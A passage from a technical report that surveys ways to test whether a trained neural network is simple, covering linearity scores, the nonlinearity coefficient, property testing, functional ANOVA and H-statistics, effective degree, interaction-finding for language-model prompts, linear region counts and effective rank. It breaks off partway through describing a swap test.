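A harder problem is that blends of real inputs are often unlike any real input. Halfway between two photographs is a double exposure, and if smoking is coded as 0 or 1, halfway between a smoker and a non-smoker is 0.5, a value no real person has. Seldon has an option to sample only from the training data to keep out unrealistic inputs, but the blends of those samples are still new points. The surrogate test avoids blends, so the two tests can disagree. For example, if a network's only input is whether somebody smokes, its function is always linear on real data, because a straight line passes through any two points.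 The blend test would still find a gap if the network's output curved between 0 and 1.

One can also check sums and multiples, since a linear function without a constant satisfies f(x + z) = f(x) + f(z) and f(kx) = k f(x). A constant breaks both rules, so one has to subtract f(0) from each output first. For example, if f(x) = 2x + 1, then f(1) + f(1) is 6 but f(2) is 5. Sums also tend to lie even further from the data than blends do.

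### Comparing slopes

A linear function has the same slopes everywhere. The Jacobian of a network at an input is the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input variable. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) uses how much the Jacobian varies across inputs to measure nonlinearity in networks that predict brain activity.

The *nonlinearity coefficient* (NLC), which Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, introduced, compares the slopes with the overall spread of the outputs. For one input and one output it is

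NLC = √( E[f′(x)²] × Var(x) / Var(f(x)) )

The numerator is the variance the output would have across the whole range of the data if the curve were replaced by its tangent at one point, averaged over all the points where the tangent could be drawn. Every tangent to a linear function is the function itself, so the NLC is 1. With many inputs and outputs, the formula becomes √( E[Tr(J Σₓ Jᵀ)] / Tr(Σ_f) ), where J is the Jacobian, Σₓ and Σ_f are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

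If x follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the nonlinearity coefficient (NLC) of x² is √2, or about 1.41. The NLC of sin(kx) is close to k when k is large, so it grows with the number of oscillations. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (Philipp, 2021) proves that for Gaussian inputs the NLC is at least 1, and at least √2 when the best linear fit is flat.

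Both results are cases of a more general relation with the linearity score. One can split any well-behaved function of Gaussian inputs into uncorrelated parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, plus a constant. The square of the NLC is the average degree of these parts, weighted by their shares of the variance. The linear part's share is λ, and every other part has a degree of at least 2. Therefore NLC² ≥ λ + 2(1 − λ), which rearranges to

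λ ≥ 2 − NLC²

An NLC of 1.05, for example, guarantees a linearity score of at least 0.89. Above √2 there is no guarantee.

A high linearity score does not guarantee a low NLC. The function x + 0.1 sin(50x) has a linearity score of 0.995 and an NLC of 3.7. The ripple adds little to the average error of a linear fit, but it makes the slope swing between −4 and 6, so a small increase in x can lower the output. The NLC is the more relevant number for people who want to know how a small change in the input would change a decision.

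The NLC can fall below 1 for data far from Gaussian. This happens, for example, when the inputs form two tight clusters and the function is a steep S-shaped curve that rises between them. The slopes at the data points are nearly zero, so the NLC is nearly zero too, although a straight line through the two clusters fits the outputs well.

Philipp and Carbonell measured the nonlinearity coefficient (NLC) in 750 randomly chosen architectures. Before training, it closely matched a more laborious measure of how far one can move from an input before the tangent approximation becomes inaccurate. The networks with the lowest test errors after training had started with an NLC between about 1 and 3. Training usually reduced the NLC, though very large values stayed large.

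The NLC compounds with depth. It is 1.21 for a single ReLU, and was 7,376 for an untrained network with 48 ReLU layers. Teney and colleagues, by contrast, found that random ReLU networks compute smooth functions at any depth. The 48-layer network used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals at each layer, and this may account for much of the difference. But the NLC also rises with depth in ReLU networks without batch normalisation, because their outputs become nearly constant and the coefficient divides by the spread of the outputs. An almost flat function can therefore have a high NLC if its small variations are irregular.

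*Neural Expansion* (2026) measured how far one could move from an input, in networks that classify handwritten digits, before the cosine similarity between the tangent's prediction and the true output fell below 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are in exact proportion.) In the untrained network this distance was 0.2 to 0.4 in every direction. In the trained network it was about 0.4 in the directions that affected the output most and 1.2 in those that affected it least. This agrees with Philipp and Carbonell's finding that training usually makes networks more linear. However, part of the increase in distance is automatic, because the tangent's prediction must stay close to the true output in directions where the output barely changes.

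### What random queries can prove

All these tests estimate an average from a sample. Computer scientists in *property testing* study what a few queries can prove about a function, and linearity was the first property they tried. The original test, by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, applies to functions from n bits to one bit. It picks two random inputs x and y and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), with all addition modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0.

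A test with few queries can show that a function f agrees with some linear function on most inputs, but not that f is exactly linear. *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz and Minton, 2010) points out that changing a linear function at a single input makes it nonlinear, and such a test will almost certainly never query that input. If f differs from every linear function on more than a fraction ε of inputs, more than a fraction ε of random pairs fail the check, and Raskhodnikova concludes in lecture slides that 2/ε repetitions are enough. With 300 repetitions, or 900 queries, a function that differs from every linear function on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing. The number of queries is the same for 20 input bits as for 1,000.

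If f is linear, then f(x) = f(y) + f(x − y) for every y. The proof therefore defines a new function g by majority vote, where g(x) is the most common value of f(y) + f(x − y) over all y. Moshkovitz and Minton show that if f rarely fails the check, then g is exactly linear and f agrees with g on most inputs. The same vote can be used to look up values of the nearby linear function without fitting it.

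In arithmetic modulo 2, though, "linear" means something different from what it means elsewhere in this report. The linear functions of bits are the parity functions, which Paren's transformers struggled to learn, and a weighted sum of ordinary numbers can't reproduce the parity of two or more bits. Testing a network for linearity in the ordinary sense requires a version of the test for real numbers.

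*Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (Fleming and Yoshida, 2019) gives a test for whether a function f is close to linear on a reference distribution. The test first checks identities such as f(x − y) = f(x) − f(y) at random Gaussian points. If f passes, the test computes the nearby linear function g at points p from the reference distribution and checks that f(p) = g(p). To find g(p), it chooses a whole number k large enough that p/k is close to zero, computes f(p/k − x) + f(x) for several random Gaussian points x, and multiplies the result by k. The division is necessary because real numbers have no uniform distribution. When p/k is close to zero, p/k − x has almost the same distribution as x, so most choices of x still give the correct value, g(p/k).

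For continuous functions, which include networks with ReLU or hyperbolic tangent activations, the number of queries depends on ε but not on the number of inputs n. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) reduced the number of queries to a constant multiple of 1/ε, which is the best possible. The function must have no constant term, so f(0) would again have to be subtracted from a network's output first.

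These tests need queries away from natural data because they compare f at related points such as x, y and x − y, and a dataset rarely contains such triples. Fleming and Yoshida prove that a test limited to randomly sampled points needs a number of samples at least proportional to n. With fewer than n points, some linear function generally fits the outputs perfectly whatever f is, which is why R-squared equaled 1 in the optical study. The surrogate test is in effect limited in this way, since it uses more than n points to determine a linear function and then checks that function on new points.

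For most networks, the surrogate test is the better choice. With 1,000 inputs, it takes a few thousand runs of the network, which usually requires little compute. The query-based test takes fewer runs, but it uses Gaussian noise as input. A network that is linear on every natural input but nonlinear on noise would probably fail, because acceptance is guaranteed only for functions that are linear everywhere.

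The query-based tests also tolerate very little deviation from linearity. Fleming and Yoshida's version checks for exact equality, which a trained network would almost never satisfy. *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) allows a function to deviate from linearity by a small α everywhere, but guarantees rejection only for functions that deviate by more than a much larger β on a fraction ε of inputs. In its general theorem, the ratio of β to α grows exponentially with a power of n. The allowance α is meant for rounding errors and is far too small to cover the curvature of a typical network.

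Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals*, measure distance by the average size of the error instead of the share of inputs with any error. This makes more sense for real numbers, since adding a tiny constant to a function changes its value at every input. But a function that is linear except for a huge spike in a tiny region can have an arbitrarily large average error, and no fixed number of queries will reliably find the spike. They therefore have to assume a limit on the size of the function's outputs.

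A weaker guarantee is more useful for a trained network. One can fix a surrogate and a tolerance, then draw 300 fresh inputs from the reference distribution. If the surrogate matches the network to within the tolerance on all 300, one can be 95% confident that its error exceeds the tolerance on less than 1% of that distribution. This holds for any network of any input dimension, but it doesn't limit how large the errors are in the remaining 1%.

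### Logits, probabilities and labels

Eshbaugh's score is for networks that predict a quantity. For a classifier, one could test the logit, the probability or the label, and their scores can differ. Suppose a two-class network has the logit ax, where x is a standard Gaussian input and a is a positive constant. The logit has a linearity score of 1. The probability is an S-shaped function of x, with a score of about 0.98 when a = 1. As a increases, the S approaches a step and the score falls towards 0.64. The labels, coded as 0 and 1, already form that step, so their score is 0.64 for every a, even though a linear classifier reproduces all of them.

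Agreement on labels can also make a network look simpler than it is. If the logit is x + x³, the label depends only on whether x is positive, so a linear classifier again agrees with it perfectly, although the logit is strongly curved. Labels show only where the boundary between the classes lies. That is enough if people will use only the network's decisions, but not if they will use its probabilities, for example to set a price or decide which cases need a second look.

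Seldon recommends testing the logits, because the final conversion to probabilities is highly nonlinear. If only the probabilities are available and there are two classes, one can recover the logit from the probability p as log(p/(1 − p)). With more classes, the logarithm of each probability equals that class's logit minus a term that is the same for all classes but varies from input to input. Seldon's tool ignores this term, and according to its documentation, the result may differ from a test on the logits.

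Suppose a two-class network has the logits x and 0, which are both linear. The first class's log-probabilities at x = −4 and x = 4 average −2.02, but its log-probability at the midpoint is −0.69, so the tool would report a clear departure from linearity. Subtracting one class's log-probability from another's removes the shared term and leaves the difference between their logits, which one can then test like any other network's output.

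## How can one test for few interactions or low degree?

A nonlinear function can still be simple, for example because it is additive or combines its inputs only in pairs. To detect this, one can split the learned function into parts that involve one input, two inputs, three inputs and so on, and measure how much of the output's variance each part accounts for.

### The functional ANOVA

The standard way to do this is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). As SLDS LMU's *Additive Decomposition* sets out, it writes the function as a sum:

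f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

The constant g₀ is the average output. Each gⱼ is the effect of one input, averaged over the others. Each gⱼₖ is the joint effect of two inputs minus the constant and their separate effects. The sum continues up to a term that involves every input. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ terms, but in a simple function most of them are close to zero.

Suppose a network has two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table splits the network's four outputs into their parts.

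| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Constant | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | −2 | −1.5 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | +2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | −2 | +1.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 3.5 | +2 | +1.5 | +1 |

The average output is 3.5. When x₁ is 1, the outputs are 3 and 8, which average 5.5, so the effect of x₁ = 1 is +2. The interaction is what remains of each row's output after subtracting the average and the separate effects of x₁ and x₂. The variances of the x₁ effect, the x₂ effect and the interaction are 4, 2.25 and 1, which add up to the output's variance of 7.25. The interaction therefore carries 14% of the variance, and the best additive model has an R-squared of 0.86.

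The formulas 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂ and 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 4(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) describe the same function, but the effect of x₁ seems to be 2 in the first and 4 in the second. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, by Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, calls this an identifiability problem, because one can move effects between single inputs and interactions without changing any prediction. The functional ANOVA resolves this by giving an interaction only the variance that terms with fewer inputs cannot represent, which leads to the second formula.

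That split depends on the reference distribution. If each input equals 1 in 90% of cases instead of 50%, the interaction's share falls from 14% to about 3%.

Giles Hooker used the decomposition to test for additive structure. For any set of inputs, the test adds up the variances of every term that includes the whole set. If the total for a pair of inputs is zero, the function is a sum of two functions, one that doesn't depend on the first input and one that doesn't depend on the second.

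One can estimate this total without working out any of the terms. Take the values (x₁, x₂) from one random data point and (x₁′, x₂′) from another, hold all other inputs fixed, and compute

d = f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁′, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂′) + f(x₁′, x₂′)

Every term that lacks x₁ or x₂ cancels. If the inputs are independent, the average of d² is four times the total. In the example, the two points differ in both inputs a quarter of the time. d is 4 or −4 in those cases and 0 otherwise, so the average of d² is 16/4 = 4 and the total is 4/4 = 1, as in the table.

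### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a related measure, the H-statistic, which has become a common tool for black-box models. It uses partial dependence. To find the partial dependence Fⱼ at a value v, one sets input j to v in every row of the data, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the model's outputs. Fⱼₖ does the same for two inputs at once. After shifting all of these to have a mean of zero, one computes

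H²ⱼₖ = Σ (Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ)² / Σ Fⱼₖ²

where both sums run over the data points. This is the share of the pair's joint effect that two separate curves miss. In the example it is 1/7.25, or 0.14.

With 1,000 data points, computing Fⱼₖ alone for a single pair of inputs takes a million runs of the model, and 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs. Friedman and Popescu therefore also give a version that tests whether one input interacts with any of the others, so one can drop the inputs that don't before testing pairs.

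The denominator contains only the variance due to the pair, so two inputs that hardly affect the output can still have a high H. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a model, a sum of many small decision trees, fitted to a target whose only true interaction was between x₁ and x₂. The pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀) had the highest H, although the target used none of those four inputs. The trees had probably fitted a little noise in these inputs, making H a ratio of two tiny numbers. Friedman and Popescu had warned that H does not reflect how much an interaction matters to the whole model. To measure that, they suggest dividing by the variance of the whole output instead.

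Training on noisy data can produce interactions that the real relationship lacks. To estimate how large the interaction statistic H would be by chance, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model to the data, create new labels by adding its shuffled errors to its predictions, train a full model on those labels, and compute H again. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of H when the real relationship is additive. Someone who only wants to know what the network computes doesn't need this step, because an interaction learned from noise is still part of the learned function.

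### Correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs causes more trouble. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.95, and the network computes x₁x₂. The partial dependence on each input is flat because the other input averages zero, so H² is 1 and the function looks like pure interaction. But x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal on real inputs, so the additive function (x₁² + x₂²)/2 matches the network with an R-squared above 0.997.

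The two results disagree because they use different inputs. Partial dependence combines each value of x₁ with every value of x₂ in the data, including pairs such as 2 and −2 that practically never occur together. Hooker's test has the same weakness when it swaps values between data points. Training barely constrains a network's output on such inputs, and the interactions that these tests find may exist only there. Friedman and Popescu also point out that if the true relationship is a curve in one input, a model can fit it just as well with an interaction between that input and a correlated one.

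Hooker later proposed a version of the decomposition that gives little weight to improbable combinations of inputs, but it is hard to estimate. According to Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, the decomposition has an explicit form when inputs are independent, but finding a tractable form for dependent inputs remains challenging. A more practical check is to fit an additive surrogate to the network's outputs on real inputs and measure how closely it matches the network on new ones.

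### Effective degree

Counting interactions ignores how the function varies with each individual input. For example, sin(50x) has no interactions but is still complex, since approximating it well over a wide range takes a polynomial of high degree. The degree of a polynomial is the largest total power in any of its terms, so x₁² and x₁x₂ both have degree 2.

Fitting a polynomial to a whole network is rarely feasible. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs, and a general polynomial of degree 3 in that many inputs has about 4.8 billion coefficients. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, avoid this by examining the network only along straight lines:

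1. Pick two data points at random and blend them in varying proportions, which gives a line from one to the other.
2. Run the network at a series of points along the line, placed more densely near the ends to keep the fit stable.
3. Let t run from −1 to 1 along the line, and fit the outputs with a sum c₀T₀(t) + c₁T₁(t) + c₂T₂(t) + …. The Chebyshev polynomials T₀ = 1, T₁ = t, T₂ = 2t² − 1 and so on oscillate faster as their degree rises.
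4. Multiply the size of each coefficient by its degree and add up the results. This is the effective degree, Σ|cₖ|k. Dividing it by Σ|cₖ| gives a normalised version.
5. Average over many pairs of data points.

For example, if the outputs along a line are 3 + 2T₁ + 0.5T₂, the effective degree is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and the normalised version is 3/5.5, or about 0.55.

Testing along lines can still detect interactions between inputs. For example, x₁x₂ becomes a quadratic in t along any line where both inputs change. Zhang and colleagues prove that a polynomial keeps its full degree along almost every line between random data points, provided that the data fill a region of the input space instead of lying on a thin surface within it.

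Effective degree can differ from a polynomial's ordinary degree, though. The curve t² equals ½T₀ + ½T₂, so both versions give it 1, the same as the straight line t. The raw version also grows with the size of the outputs. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to compute polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 5, and their effective degrees were 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92, in the right order. But when they doubled the outputs of the linear function, its score rose to 1.34, higher than the original quadratic's. The normalised version hardly changed with scale, but it gave the polynomial of degree 5 a score of only 1.17. One can therefore use effective degree to compare networks with similar outputs, but not to determine the degree of the polynomial a network has learned.

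Zhang and colleagues mainly use effective degree to predict the generalisation gap, which is a network's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. They trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), three times each. Effective degree had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the gap, higher than two measures of sharpness, which is how much the training error rises when the weights change slightly. The overall size of the weights was negatively correlated with the gap. For each measure, they reported the best result among several variants, which tends to inflate the correlations, including those for sharpness.

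The correlation weakened only slightly when the lines ran between images of random noise instead of photographs. So the measure partly reflects how irregular the network is everywhere, not just near real images.

Zhang and colleagues penalised effective degree during training, which raised the test accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%. When they computed the penalty along lines between noise images, it had no benefit, and accuracy was 87.3%. This experiment is better evidence that simplicity makes a network generalise than a correlation across 27 training recipes, which does not show causation.

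### Grokking

Changes in effective degree are also informative during grokking, when a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to generalise. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 30% of all possible division problems modulo 97. In this arithmetic, a divided by b is the whole number c from 0 to 96 for which bc and a leave the same remainder after division by 97.

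Effective degree rose while the network memorised, peaked near the point where its error on unseen problems dropped, and then fell. The size of the weights only grew, and the sharpness measures either declined too early or fluctuated. The rise and fall in effective degree suggest that the memorised solution was more complicated than the general one that replaced it. Training can therefore make a learned function simpler, although in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues the function became steadily more complex. Testing for simplicity partway through training may therefore give a very different result from testing at the end.

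Effective degree depends only on the network's behaviour on lines between data points, so it can miss behaviour elsewhere. If a network behaves abnormally when a small patch of pixels has a particular pattern, a few hundred lines between ordinary images will almost certainly miss it. Most points on these lines are also blends of two images, which the network will never receive in use. The measure does not identify which inputs interact either, since the additive function x₁² + x₂² and the pure interaction x₁x₂ have the same degree.

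A low effective degree is also not evidence that the network uses the right feature. Zhang and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment on photographs joined to digits. With or without the penalty, the network relied on the digit, and its accuracy fell to about 48% when they scrambled the digits.

### Masking the words of a prompt

None of these methods suits a language model, because one can't average over all values of a word as one can over temperatures. But one can remove words and see how the output changes. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" a positive effect each, but the praise comes from the two together.

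Each word in a text of n words can be either present or masked, so there are 2ⁿ versions of the text. The output, such as the logit for "positive review", is a function of these n bits. Any such function is a sum of terms, one for each set of words. Each term is a coefficient times +1 if the number of masked words in the set is even, or times −1 if it is odd. This sum is the functional ANOVA for random masks. In the two-input example above, the coefficients have sizes 3.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.

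With 100 words there are about 10³⁰ coefficients, far too many to compute one by one. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few are large, and choose the masks so that the results give sums of groups of coefficients. Many groups then contain just one large coefficient. To identify the set of words it belongs to, they repeat the queries with certain words switched from present to masked or back. This reverses the coefficient's sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words. After several switches, the pattern of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code makes this possible even when the small coefficients corrupt some of the signs.

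In the main experiments, this took about 31,000 model runs for texts of 93 to 215 words, and 43,000 for texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. The table compares the fidelity on new random masks with that of the best method that scores words (or sentences) separately.

| Task | Length of input | Average number of terms | Fidelity of SPEX | Fidelity without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
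| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Questions across several articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions clearly matter, but the results only partly support the idea that a few of them explain an output. For the shortest reviews, the near-perfect match used an average of 37% of all possible terms, though many of these may be tiny. For long texts, the terms used are a very small fraction of those possible, but they leave a quarter to a half of the variance unexplained, which could come from a great many small interactions. The number of terms also falls as texts get longer, which may reflect the limited number of queries rather than a simpler function.

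*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of queries by a factor of about ten. It relies on the large interactions usually being hierarchical: if three words matter jointly, so do pairs of them. In two tasks, an average of over 80% of the sets formed by dropping one word from one of the largest interactions were also among the largest. Decision trees find this structure easily, so the method fits a sum of small trees to the outputs for random masks and then calculates the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of all the trees together. The method does poorly on functions without a hierarchy. In a simulation with ten interactions of five inputs each and no smaller ones, the trees had no partial answer to build on, as in the parity problem that Paren's transformers struggled with.

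These methods can help explain why a model gave a particular answer. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and it answered wrongly 92% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley" combined with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that it was reproducing the well-known original puzzle.

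But each result describes only one text and its masked versions. A model could use few interactions on every text but different ones each time, in which case its function as a whole would not be simple. The masked versions are also an odd reference distribution, because each word has an even chance of being present. Nearly all the masked versions of a 300-word review lack between 120 and 180 of its words. High fidelity on such fragments does not guarantee a good match when one or two words of the full review change.

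### Counting linear regions

In a ReLU network, one could also measure complexity by counting the regions where the function is exactly linear. In theory, this count can grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, cite a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth that a network can compute with only 3n + 4 units, but they show that slight random changes to the network's weights destroy most of the teeth.

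"Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks" proves that in a network with random weights, the average number of linear regions along a line is proportional to the number of units. The paper also reports experiments on networks of various shapes trained to read handwritten digits. The number of regions along lines through the training images started close to the number of units, dipped early in training, and then rose again. It never moved far from its initial value, although the networks reached 95% to 98% accuracy.

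A region count therefore mostly measures the network's size. If the count is about the same before and after training, it can hardly show whether the network has learned something simple. It also doesn't measure how much the slope changes from one region to the next. Suppose a line starts with a slope of 1, and 1,000 units each increase the slope by 0.00001 at different points. The resulting function has 1,001 regions, but its slope only rises to 1.01, so it is practically straight. The function |x| has two regions, yet if x is evenly spread around zero, the best linear fit explains none of its variance.

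### Simple in other coordinates

The results of all these tests depend on the coordinates used for the inputs. For example, the interaction between x₁ and x₂ in (x₁ + x₂)² disappears if x₁ + x₂ is used as a single input. Ba's *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* studies functions whose ANOVA decomposition has few terms only after a suitable change of coordinates.

A more striking case is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart in 2023. It had learned to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Like the network that learned division, it memorised first and generalised later. Nanda's team found that it treats each number as a set of angles and adds the angles. Its score for a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

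cos(w(a + b − c))

for about five values of w, each a multiple of 2π/113. All the cosines reach their maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

Tests on the raw numbers a and b would make this network look as complicated as possible. For any fixed a, the cosine completes a whole number of cycles as b runs from 0 to 112, so it averages zero. Neither number therefore has an effect on its own, H² is 1, and the best additive model explains none of the variance. Using a + b as the input removes the interaction, but the curve still oscillates many times and has a high degree.

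The picture changes if one replaces a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Since

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and sin(w(a + b)) has a similar formula, the score for each answer becomes a polynomial of degree 2 with a few dozen terms at most. A network of this kind makes the change of coordinates itself when it converts each number into a list of internal values. That may be part of the reason why effective degree fell after grokking on modular division, because for inputs that are symbols, Zhang and colleagues' method draws its lines through a continuous representation rather than between the symbols themselves.

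A Fourier transform splits a function into waves. An analyst who applied one to the 113 × 113 table of scores for one answer would immediately see the few frequencies. For most networks, however, nobody knows in advance which transform to try.

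## What does a low rank show, and in which part of the model?

Better coordinates are easier to find when they are fixed weighted combinations of the inputs. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂, and we can discover this from the rank of a matrix without first guessing the sum. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions spanned by its rows. Researchers have measured the rank of a network's weights, its activations (the numbers its units pass on), its slopes with respect to the inputs, and its outputs. A network can have a low rank in one of these and a high rank in another.

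### Effective rank

Any matrix is a sum of basic patterns, each of which maps one weighted combination of the inputs to one output direction. A pattern's strength is its *singular value*, and the matrix's algebraic rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Training almost never makes a singular value exactly zero, so a trained matrix usually has the highest algebraic rank its shape allows, even if most of its patterns are negligible.

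The *effective rank* takes the strengths into account. One squares the singular values, divides each square by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k patterns have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is k. If four patterns have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 1.18, although the algebraic rank is 4.

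*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) doesn't square the singular values and leaves out the exponential. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) uses the *stable rank*, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The table gives all of these for the matrix with four patterns.

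| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | 4 |
| Effective rank, singular values squared | 1.18 |
| Effective rank, singular values not squared | 2.23 |
| The same without the exponential (Huh and colleagues) | 0.80 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 |

Huh and colleagues use a scale on which a matrix with a single pattern scores 0, and a score of 2 corresponds to about 7.4 equally strong patterns. This means you can't compare effective ranks from different papers without checking the formula.

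### Weights and activations

Huh and colleagues studied the activations of the last hidden layer. They ran a network on a set of inputs, made a table of how similar the activations were for each pair of inputs, and computed the table's effective rank. In networks with random weights and 32 units per layer, the rank fell as they added layers. After training, deeper networks still had lower rank than shallower ones, even when every network fitted the training data perfectly. For networks without activation functions, the pattern held with several optimizers and when they picked the best of 100,000 random networks. They conjecture that a larger share of a deep network's possible weight settings produces low-rank activations. This resembles the explanation that networks tend to learn simple functions because more weight settings produce them.

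But low rank and simplicity are different things, and Huh and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about how simple the function is. One of their own experiments shows why. They trained ReLU networks to reproduce linear functions with up to 64 independent output directions. Shallow networks fitted these perfectly, while deep ones did worse as the rank of the target rose. If a bias towards low rank is the reason, it made some linear functions harder to learn. (A failure of the optimizer is also possible, although they tried many settings.)

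Low rank may not itself make a network generalise. Huh and colleagues replaced each linear part of an image network with a product of several matrices, with no activation functions in between. The network could still express the same functions, but its activations had a lower rank after training, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) rose from 57.0% to as much as 63.5%. When they penalised effective rank directly, accuracy rose only to 57.2%. The extra matrices also change how gradient descent updates the weights, which could account for much of the gain.

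Weight decay is a common cause of low rank in weight matrices. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) explains why. When training has converged, the gradient from weight decay cancels the gradient from the training examples, so each weight matrix is proportional to the sum of the examples' gradients. Each example's gradient has rank 1, because it is the outer product of a vector of incoming activations and a vector of error signals. If earlier layers map all the examples of a class to the same point, those examples all have the same gradient. With ten classes, the sum then contains only ten different gradients, so the matrix has a rank of at most 10. If the examples of each class are only close together, the matrix is close to one of rank at most 10. The bound on the distance grows with the spread within classes and shrinks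 as weight decay gets stronger.

In such a network, the low rank of the later layers reflects the number of classes. The function from images to classes may still be complex, because the earlier layers have already grouped the images by class.

The rank also depends on the training settings, so two models can differ in rank just because they were trained with different weight decay. *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) found lower ranks with stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and narrower layers. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports a similar dependence on weight decay in networks that predict quantities. The proofs that connect weight decay with low rank concern idealised settings, according to the review *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), but *Weight Decay Improves Language Model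 Plasticity* (2026) measured the rank of attention matrices in language models. These matrices control how the model combines information from different words, and they had nearly full rank at the usual weight decay of 0.1. At 1.0, the rank of the matrix that determines which words attend to which fell by about half, but the matrix that determines what information passes between them stayed close to full rank.

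Without a penalty on the weights, training a ReLU network may not produce a low-rank solution even when one exists. Timor and colleagues studied networks with two hidden units trained on two examples. A first layer of rank 1 can fit almost any such pair, but they prove that any perfect fit reached by gradient descent with tiny steps has rank 2 if the two inputs point more than 90 degrees apart, the two target outputs are independent, and the starting weights are small. By contrast, they prove that a very deep network that fits the data with the smallest possible weights has an average stable rank close to 1. Earlier work had proved that the matrices of a two-class classifier approach rank 1 if the network has no activation functions and a linear boundary can separate the classes. *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) extends this result to linear layers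 at the end of a ReLU network, but shows that the argument fails for ReLU layers in general.

A low-rank weight matrix can be part of a very nonlinear function. Suppose two units have the weights 1 and −1 on a single input. The inputs 1 and −1 give them the totals (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which lie on one line through the origin and so have rank 1. After the ReLU they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have rank 2, and the next layer can assign any output to each. Timor and colleagues' rank-1 solutions work this way. Súkeník and colleagues found a larger example in a simplified model with ten classes, where the class averages have rank 5 just before the last ReLU and rank 10 just after it.

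Adding units can make the curve arbitrarily complicated without raising the rank. For example, if 1,000 units have the same input weights but different biases, the weight matrix has rank 1, but the output can be any curve with 1,000 bends along the direction of those weights. Conversely, a function that copies 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has rank 1,000, even though it is linear.

### The swap test

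Morwani and colleagues test for low-dimensional dependence directly. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a few directions of the input space.
2. Take two random inputs and split each into its component along those directions and the rest.
3. Add the first input's component to the rest of the second input.
4. Check whether the network's output for this mixture matches its output for the first input.

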